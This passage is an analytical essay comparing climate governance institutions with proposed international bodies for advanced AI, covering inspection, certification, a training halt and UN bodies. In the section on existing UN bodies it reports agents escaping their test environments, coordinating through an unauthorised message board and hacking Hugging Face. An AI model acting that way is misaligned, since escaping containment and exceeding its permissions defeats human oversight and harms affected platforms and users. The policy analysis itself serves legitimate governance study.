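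A government can also leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It has emitted more greenhouse gas than any other country in history, and has sent no delegation to the global climate talks for two years running (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). The UN now estimates that all pledges together would cut emissions to 6 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, down from its earlier estimate of 10 per cent, partly because it no longer counts the American pledge. Gabbatiss (2026) calculates in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public funding pledged to help developing countries with climate change fell by more than 70 per cent in 2026.

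American voters have some control over whether the United States rejoins. They gave the Democrats both houses of Congress in November, although Congress cannot easily make President Trump rejoin, and they can choose another president in 2028. People in the Marshall Islands have as much at stake but cannot vote in American elections.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, already has the majority voting that climate talks lack. Two-thirds of the countries bound by its rules on air pollution from ships can adopt a change, which then takes effect unless a third of those countries, or countries with half the world's shipping tonnage, object. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16 for a draft that would have set a declining limit on emissions per unit of fuel and charged ships that exceeded it. Part of the money would have helped poorer countries.

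Formal adoption was due that October. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026), and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. On 4 December 2026 they postponed it again, without a vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to implement (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

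The delegates will now negotiate over a weaker text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), one option would let companies invest in their own projects and keep the returns instead of paying into a common fund. That option is based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Most countries, including China, Brazil and the EU's members, still supported the original plan, but nobody knows whether it would have won a two-thirds majority.

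The IMO's voting rule resembles the ozone treaty's, so the rule cannot explain why the treaty has worked so much better on emissions than the IMO has. The United States led the ozone effort but threatened countries that supported the IMO's. A majority can bind a minority only if its members dare to vote, and a small state that depends on American trade or visas may be afraid to.

### Islands, judges and scientists

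Small island states have had more influence than their size would suggest. They have less than 1 per cent of the world's population, but they negotiate together, and decisions require consensus, which gives them a veto. In 1994 their alliance submitted the first draft of a climate protocol, which asked rich countries to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. In Paris they got the 1.5°C goal into the agreement, against the wishes of some much larger countries.

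The islands have had less success in getting others to act on the texts they won. The world is about to pass 1.5°C of warming. In the shipping talks, the islands first wanted a flat levy on all emissions, then accepted the fuel limit as a compromise, and then saw that weakened too. Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said after the December meeting that his country might take the fight elsewhere, including to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

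Another Pacific state had already tried that court. Law students at the University of the South Pacific began a campaign in 2019, Vanuatu's government adopted it, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what duties states have over climate change. The judges answered unanimously in July 2025:

- A country's freedom to write its own pledge has limits. The pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and all pledges together should be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C.
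- States must also take proper care to prevent serious harm to the climate under customary international law, which binds countries that have left the treaties or never joined.
- Failing to control emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, can be a wrongful act. A state that commits one may have to stop, and pay compensation if a victim can show a sufficiently direct link between the act and the damage.

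The opinion gives outsiders a legal standard for judging pledges, which the Paris Agreement had lacked. Grant and Keohane argue that accountability requires sanctions as well as standards. An advisory opinion is not binding, and the ICJ can hear a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has done so in general. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, where judges can cite it in cases against their own governments, which helps people in countries with independent courts.

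Scientists face a different kind of control in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them. The authors write a full report, often more than a thousand pages long, and a short summary for policymakers. Other experts review the drafts, and then governments do. Government delegates then meet for about a week and revise each sentence of the summary until nobody objects.

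The authors are present and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments find it easier to remove a true but unwelcome finding than to add a false one. In Berlin in 2014, several governments objected to figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions from the middle groups were rising. The figures were cut from the summary but remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

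Governments that have approved a summary find it awkward to dispute later, but approval also makes the panel answerable to governments that may be embarrassed by its findings about their policies. The public has no part in the approval, and journalists may not attend the sessions.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus concluded from Kyoto's failure that a treaty with no penalty for staying out will always attract free riders. In 2015 he proposed a climate club. Each member would set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, through a tax or a market like the EU's, and would put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. Customs officers could collect the tariff, so no world body would have to enforce the carbon price on outsiders.

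Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes a year and sells $50 billion of goods to the club's members. Joining the club would mean a carbon price of $25 a tonne, which would lead the country to cut 50 million tonnes. Assuming the cost of these cuts ranges evenly from almost nothing to $25 a tonne, they would average $12.50 a tonne and cost $625 million. If the country stays out, it faces a 3 per cent tariff, which comes to $1.5 billion. If its exporters bear half of the tariff, the country loses $750 million, which is more than the cuts would cost, so it does better to join.

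If the carbon price rises to $100 and cuts grow in proportion, the country would cut 200 million tonnes at an average cost of $50 a tonne, or $10 billion in total. Quadrupling the price makes the cuts cost sixteen times as much, and the loss from a 3 per cent tariff no longer comes close to outweighing that cost.

Nordhaus found the same pattern in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club of any size held together. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of about 5 per cent achieved most of the possible benefit, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff did little. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. If that estimate is roughly right, the club works best at carbon prices well below what the damage would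 justify.

The model also leaves out much of the politics. It assumes that countries do not retaliate against the tariff, and Nordhaus acknowledged that trade law would have to change to allow it. The G7 group of rich democracies launched a Climate Club in 2022, but it is a forum for cooperation on industry and does not include his tariff. The EU's new charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods is closer to his idea, though it covers a small share of trade. Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports because most of a country's emissions come from producing things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own use.

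A club's member governments remain accountable to their own voters, who can vote to leave the club or change its price. The countries that pay the tariff have no such control. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries in Antalya complained that the EU's charge was imposed on them from outside. Countries can escape Nordhaus's tariff by joining the club, and would then presumably have a say in the price, but a poor country might reasonably ask why it should pay as much per tonne as a rich one. The ozone treaty dealt with this problem by giving poorer countries money and extra time. A climate club could give its poorer members part of the tariff revenue, but that revenue would disappear if the club succeeded in getting every country to join.

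## Which international institutions have been proposed for AI?

In spring 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee efforts to build superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, and others suggested copying the IPCC or the UN's civil aviation agency, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. These comparisons are memorable but reveal little about the more useful question of what each proposed body could make an unwilling government or company do. For example, the IAEA inspects uranium plants, but it also stores reactor fuel and helps hospitals with radiotherapy, so two people who both want "an IAEA for AI" may want different things.

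### Advice, access and research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models, three of which would have almost no power to compel anyone. Its eleven authors include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

A Commission on Frontier AI would have experts assess what is known about the technology's risks and benefits. It could follow the IPCC and let governments approve its main documents line by line, but it would have much less science to draw on. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and used 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, which would make it easier for governments to sway the findings. Ho and colleagues want members from many countries to give the commission legitimacy, but think this could make meaningful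 agreement harder to reach. They suggest that a smaller, less official panel might keep up with the technology better.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. It could gain some leverage by offering access only to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. But the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous to share, and many countries lack the schools, infrastructure and local businesses needed to benefit from AI.

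An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. But the companies would have to agree to this access, and they might refuse for fear that someone would copy their models. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the most powerful systems.

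The fourth model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and help national regulators apply them. It might also monitor compliance, and depending on how it did so, it could be little more than a forum or close to a binding agency. In the weakest version, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. The organisation could instead check whether each country had adopted suitable rules and was enforcing them, or send its own inspectors into data centres.

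Ho and colleagues do not specify voting rules for any of the four bodies, and say it is unclear what procedures would make the Governance Organization both legitimate and effective. They suggest that a few countries with frontier developers could agree on standards quickly, but might find it harder to enlist the rest of the world later.

### Four proposals with more force

Other proposals would put real pressure on countries that disagreed. Most don't specify all their procedures, so the voting column below is partly based on the rules of similar bodies.

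| Proposal | Members | Voting | Powers | Sanctions | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Any country that meets the standards | An elected council could adopt standards by two-thirds, as in aviation | Audit national regulators and withdraw certificates | Members refuse AI imports and perhaps chip exports | Member governments |
| Inspectorate | Countries that sign, above all those with frontier developers | A board could decide most matters by majority, as at the IAEA | Enter data centres and audit models | A report to the UN Security Council | The board and a conference of all members |
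| Treaty to halt superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | In effect, those two must agree | Track chips, ban large training runs and some research | Trade limits at first, and sabotage in an emergency | The coalition's governments |
| Exclusive joint laboratory | Countries that fund it and stop rival projects | Equal votes, or votes in proportion to funding | Build the most capable models | Members shut down competitors | Member governments |

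Citizens would not elect the people in charge under any of these four designs. All four depend on the long chain of delegation from voters to a secretariat, and they differ mainly in how much power the secretariat would have.

#### Certification and trade limits

The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023 that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator met them. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

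Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 American regulators ruled that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico passed a new assessment. No world body had to punish Mexico, but the scheme's force depended on the United States controlling access to a market that Mexican airlines needed.

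If a country's AI companies make a profit of $2 billion a year from sales to certified countries, and meeting the standards costs them $1 billion, the country gains by joining. The United States would be much harder to persuade. Its companies have a huge market at home, and businesses elsewhere depend on their models, so an import ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. Certification could therefore spread good rules among small and medium-sized countries without reaching the United States, where many of the leading developers are. It would not cover military AI.

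#### Inspectors and licences

Altman and his co-founders wanted an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and limit how companies could deploy their models. The IAEA is an example of how such a body might make decisions. In February 2006 its 35-country board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions ten months later. The board needed only a majority to report Iran, but any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed the sanctions.

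States may resist inspection because it could expose their secrets to rivals, or because they suspect that others will cheat undetected. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiators have never agreed on a way to verify the treaty banning biological weapons. They are somewhat more hopeful about AI because large training runs need a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. Automated monitoring might also check what a data centre is doing without revealing the model's details.

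*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further at the Security Council in September 2026 and called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to wait for permission, whereas inspection alone lets it go ahead until someone finds a breach. Each government would keep the final decision if national regulators issued the licences under shared standards, and would lose it only if an international body issued them.

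#### A halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe, and strong public support for it. The statement didn't explain how to measure either condition, and whoever decided that they had been met would hold much of the power.

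A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and put smaller runs under supervision. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Governments would track advanced chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which fit into two servers. They would also ban some research, since better methods could produce dangerous models with less computing power.

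These limits are low to leave a wide margin for error. Many university groups would come under supervision, and researchers could break the law by pursuing an idea. If a country seemed about to build superintelligence, members could disable its data centres. That might be defensible if extinction were the alternative, but the country's main rivals would be among the governments judging the danger. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

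#### One laboratory

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such projects on their territory and share the benefits of the consortium's work.

An AI institution's voting rule would affect which countries join and who controls it. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, tied votes to investment, which at first gave the United States 61 per cent of the votes. Equal votes might keep the United States and China from joining, but votes by investment could give one country control of an extremely powerful technology.

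A single laboratory would end the race between developers, provided nobody built another in secret. It would also remove the competitors whose work helps outsiders judge a laboratory's claims. Member governments would have to rely on the laboratory's own staff to tell them whether its systems were safe, unless they paid for a separate team of evaluators. If the staff or a faction of members took control of the laboratory, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist them with.

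### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the United States proposed exclusive international control of dangerous nuclear technology. Early that year, a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who chaired a public power company, had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop other countries from building bombs, because they would have to work out whether each government-run uranium plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. The group therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant. Any such plant outside its control would then be illegal and an unmistakable warning of a weapons programme. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil.

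President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. In the version he presented on 14 June 1946, Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto. That December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

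The order of steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch's version would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet version would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether others were cheating. The veto was another obstacle, because most UN members then sided with Washington, and Moscow expected to lose votes without it. Stalin's government also depended on secrecy, which foreign inspectors would have threatened.

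Neither side was desperate for a deal, either. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American programme, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to catch up, so Washington saw little reason to make a more generous offer. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded, but Stalin's determination to have a bomb makes it doubtful.

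### What exists in late 2026

No AI institution on the scale of the Atomic Development Authority is under negotiation. The UN has created two bodies, neither of which can give orders. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described, and it has already given governments a shared account of one security incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

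The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every UN member a chance to speak. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly held an initial session in September 2025, which covered social, economic and scientific questions but not military ones. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in 2026, up from five in 2022.

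#### The Security Council's briefing

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that such AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain, and so falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing warnings, which is much less than the inspecting authority he proposed in 2023. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop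 biological weapons, along with ways to verify what models can do.

Governments disagreed about where control should lie. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to make rules together under the UN (尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, in Chinese). Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks should proceed by consensus. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said AI companies were admitting that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

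#### Calls for something stronger

That same week, Finland and Norway led a declaration calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models instead of corporate self-regulation. More than 20 countries and the EU signed it, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). The declaration sets a goal but doesn't create a body to pursue it. Countries that host no frontier developer give up little by asking for oversight of companies elsewhere, though they also have few other ways to protect themselves.

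Singapore signed the declaration, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries should consider a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, but not too late for shared rules. He compared these to traffic lights, which mean the same thing in New York and Beijing. He also wanted rigorous tests before companies deploy new systems, a way to intervene when those systems misbehave, and perhaps an institution that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

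A framework convention is easier to join than a treaty with limits because it postpones the hardest decisions, but that delay is also a weakness for AI. The 1992 climate convention led to targets that did not take effect until 2005, and a similar delay for AI would last until around 2040.

In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight, and he returned to the theme at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and accountability for companies. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree.

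Britain hopes to make progress on AI governance through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and is small enough to negotiate quickly. But it has no court or inspectors and decides by consensus, so a compact would probably depend on members keeping their promises. Most countries would also have no seat of their own.

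#### China's organisation and a channel to Washington

China has gone furthest in founding a new institution. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Brunei and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

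Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). This makes it closer to a mix of Ho and colleagues' standards body and access collaborative than to an inspectorate. Technical standards can still be influential, because countries that build their systems around them find it expensive to switch. Guterres attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

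The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Such a warning could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But the mechanism would leave each government in charge of its own laboratories, and people in other countries would have no part in it.

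### "Drift toward global governance"

The US government objects to many of these proposals on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

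One of his reasons is that control would delay the benefits. Borenstein and Peltz report that he wanted America's allies and partners to share in them, and did not think worries about control justified a pause or a new global structure. President Trump gave the race with China as another reason that week for rejecting efforts to control the technology. In 2025, Kratsios also argued for self-government, contrasting management by bureaucracies with the independence of sovereign nations.

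The argument that regulation would delay AI's benefits has some force against licensing or a halt, since either could hold up a useful medicine, but much less against a scientific panel, which wouldn't delay anything. The race with China is a good reason to reject limits that apply only to Americans, but a weaker one to reject verified limits on both countries.

Opposing even the panel makes more sense if one institution tends to lead to another, and that fear has some basis. The climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets, but the United States stayed out of them. A framework convention on AI could not bind the United States against its will either. Pressure from foreign markets is a more realistic threat to American independence. The EU already applies its AI Act to American companies that want European customers, and a certification scheme could create the same pressure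 across many countries without US consent.

The argument about self-government is the most relevant to democratic accountability. Americans can vote out the officials who set their country's AI policy, but they could not vote out the head of an international agency. This argument doesn't apply to people in other countries, who cannot vote out American officials or the head of an international agency.

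China takes the opposite position, at least in public. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have more say. He condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)). This appeals to governments that American export controls cut off from the best technology. But China gives up little by supporting global governance if it can still refuse to comply. Fu wanted a framework based on broad consensus, and nothing in Xinhua's account commits China to admitting inspectors or obeying a vote it had lost.

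### One body or several?

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that any single institution could govern AI. It expects a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions like the one that already exists for climate change, and prefers this arrangement for three reasons. First, explaining the science, spreading access and regulating military uses are different jobs that may need different institutions. Second, membership can vary with the task. For example, every country could help assess the evidence, while only the few with the relevant technology negotiate a limit. Third, governments can start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

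This last advantage weakens democratic oversight, because parliaments usually have to approve a treaty, while ministers can often agree to a voluntary code without a vote. The Manchester Compact could raise this problem. The magazine Business Quarter reported in December that the British prime minister wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, so Parliament might debate a law whose main ideas other governments had already settled.

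The Carnegie Endowment also warns that having several bodies can leave gaps, duplicate work and make it harder to hold governments to account. Countries that dislike one institution can turn to another or set up a rival. Governance of cyberspace has become badly fragmented in this way because the major powers disagree.

How much overlap between institutions matters depends on the task. If two organisations both train regulators in poor countries, they will probably waste some money at worst. But if they set different limits on training runs, a developer can move to a country that applies the looser limit, which makes the stricter one much less effective. Countries could avoid this by putting the few limits that everyone must keep in a single agreement and leaving research, access and technical standards to many bodies. The United States and China would both have to join that agreement, and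 so far neither has offered to let anyone else overrule its decisions.

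## How do the AI proposals compare with climate governance?

Several of the AI proposals borrow from climate governance, including the UN's scientific panel and Singapore's idea of a framework convention. A borrowed institution is likely to work only if the new problem resembles the old one in relevant ways. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI resembles climate change closely enough. Governments still find it hard to act on climate change, even though it is slow and scientists largely agree about it. AI moves fast, and scientists have no similar agreement about it.

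AI looks easier to govern mainly because far fewer actors matter, which that contrast leaves out. The table below compares the two problems on seven features. Its emissions figures come from Argus Media, reporting the European Commission's EDGAR database, and from Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions independently of governments. The computing figures come from the research group Epoch AI and from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Other rows draw on *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how a limit on AI training should end, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI.

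| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors who matter | Six economies produced 62% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 | In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in AI clusters, and China 15% | Argus Media; Epoch AI |
| Speed of change | Emissions, leaving out land use, rose 0.7% in 2025 | Computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | Argus Media; Stanford HAI |
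| Ease of measurement | Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions within about two months | Outsiders can estimate the number of chips, but not easily what the chips are doing | Climate TRACE; Hatz |
| Agreement on the science | Fairly clear | No consensus | Chesterman |
| Who gains from restraint | Everyone, but mostly later, while the country that cuts pays now | Everyone, if it prevents a catastrophe, but the United States would risk a lead of about seven months | Finke |
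| Military value | Low for most emissions cuts | High, because the technology has both civilian and military uses | Hatz |
| Can a mistake be undone? | Partly: temperatures could fall again by 2100, but changes to ice sheets and corals may be irreversible | A company can withdraw a bad system, but nobody can recall a model that others have copied | Desdemona Despair; Hatz |

A strong authority would be more useful for AI because the technology changes fast and mistakes can be irreversible, so the authority could act before the evidence is complete. But governments that still doubt the danger at that stage, and see military value in AI, will be reluctant to let outsiders restrict it. Finke describes AI as combining the possible human extinction associated with nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifice that environmental treaties demand. Climate governance is a precedent only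 for the economic sacrifice.

### Does everyone have to take part?

The economist Scott Barrett offers a way to work out how many countries an agreement needs. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, classifies global public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the five classes:

- **Single best effort.** One country or coalition can supply the good for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid.
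- **Weakest link.** The result depends on whoever does least. The world cannot eradicate polio while one country still has it.
- **Aggregate effort.** The result depends on what all countries do in total, as with cuts in emissions.
- **Mutual restraint.** Countries have to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons.
- **Coordination.** Countries have to do the same thing, such as measuring time in the same way.

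Suppose 100 countries each emit one unit of carbon dioxide and a treaty calls for each to halve its emissions. If all of them do, the total falls from 100 units to 50. If 90 do, it falls to 55, so the treaty still achieves 90 per cent of the intended cut.

Now suppose ten laboratories could each build an AI system that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and each will build it unless it joins a ban. If nine join, the ban has the same 90 per cent participation, but the tenth still builds the system and the catastrophe happens, though the ban may have delayed it.

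The result is less stark if the danger is a matter of chance. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it goes ahead, the total risk is about 65 per cent when all ten go ahead and 10 per cent when only one does, so a ban that nine joined would remove roughly 85 per cent of the risk. A ban therefore works rather like an emissions treaty if the danger comes from accidents that most developers would avoid, but more like polio eradication if any system above a certain level of capability is dangerous, whoever builds it.

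The number of countries that sign a treaty can also be a misleading measure of how much it covers. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much. The United States produced 11.1 per cent of emissions in 2025, so a treaty that every other country joined could still cover almost 89 per cent. An AI treaty that every UN member except the United States and China joined would have 191 of a possible 193 members, but could cover only about a tenth of the computing power in AI clusters. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data up to August 2026 shows that those two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

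Some parts of AI safety don't require restraint. AI Impacts classes the technical problem of keeping a very capable AI under control as a single best effort, because one country's solution could serve everyone. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so publishing it could help people build dangerous systems.

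Governments sometimes restrain themselves without a world authority. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and AI Impacts attributes this to a taboo that arose partly because governments understood what nuclear war would mean. A similar taboo against building certain AI systems would be harder to maintain, because everyone would know if a government had used a nuclear weapon, while a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

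### Could an IPCC for AI keep up?

The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. Its physical science volume considered papers accepted by the end of January 2021, and governments approved the summary that August. The six-month gap did little harm because the main findings about the climate did not change in that time. At the growth rate in the table, the world's AI computing capacity would nearly double in six months.

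Expert panels can work faster when they don't have to wait for every government to accept every sentence, and two AI panels have worked without that requirement. Governments commissioned an international report on AI safety at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The full report, led by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025, and an update followed that October. The UN's new panel described the July 2026 break-out of OpenAI's agents within months of the event.

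Findings are easier to ignore when governments haven't formally approved them. A panel on AI could ask governments to approve only the conclusions that change slowly, such as which kinds of test are reliable, and let its experts report on new models and incidents on their own. Governments would then have endorsed the method behind those reports, even if they hadn't approved each result.

Access to evidence may be a bigger problem than speed. Climate scientists can sample the air without an oil company's permission. The Carnegie Endowment notes that private corporations develop most advanced AI systems and do not share enough information about them. A panel that only reviewed published research would depend on what the companies it was assessing chose to publish. To avoid this, it would need a right to information that the IPCC has never needed, and only governments with authority over those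 companies could grant that right.

### Can AI wait for protocols?

The obvious objection to a framework convention is that negotiations are slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. They also compare two rounds of trade talks. In the 1947 round, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut.

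The comparison suggests that a small group could agree on AI limits fairly quickly. But a few states have much more at stake in AI than the rest, and industry knows much more about it than governments do. Cihon and colleagues cite research showing that either condition slows talks on new technologies.

AI already has one framework convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national defence, the most contentious subject. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but that it was still not binding in March 2026, 18 months after it opened for signature.

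The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol only two years later, and they have since been able to tighten the protocol's limits without a new treaty. An AI convention could include its first protocol from the start, with a similar rule for adjusting it. This would remove much of the delay but make the convention harder for governments to join.

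Chesterman doubts that anything less than a crisis will produce major new institutions. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA grew out of the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, the best reason for an early convention may be that negotiators would already have a forum and a draft when a crisis came, though this would help only if the world could recover from the first serious AI disaster.

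A limit on AI also needs a way to decide when it is no longer necessary, which the climate treaties lack. The world will always need a stable climate, but most proposals to limit AI would relax the limit once development is safe. Finke examined how comparable agreements can end, including the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and several arms control agreements, and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Their rules on ending mainly cover individual states that want to leave.

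Finke recommends a limit on training for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Each possible test has a weakness:

- If the limit simply expires on a known date, companies can spend the time preparing to race again.
- If a council of experts has to declare AI safe, governments may feel that they have handed over a political decision.
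- If the test is very precise, companies may find ways to pass it without making AI any safer.

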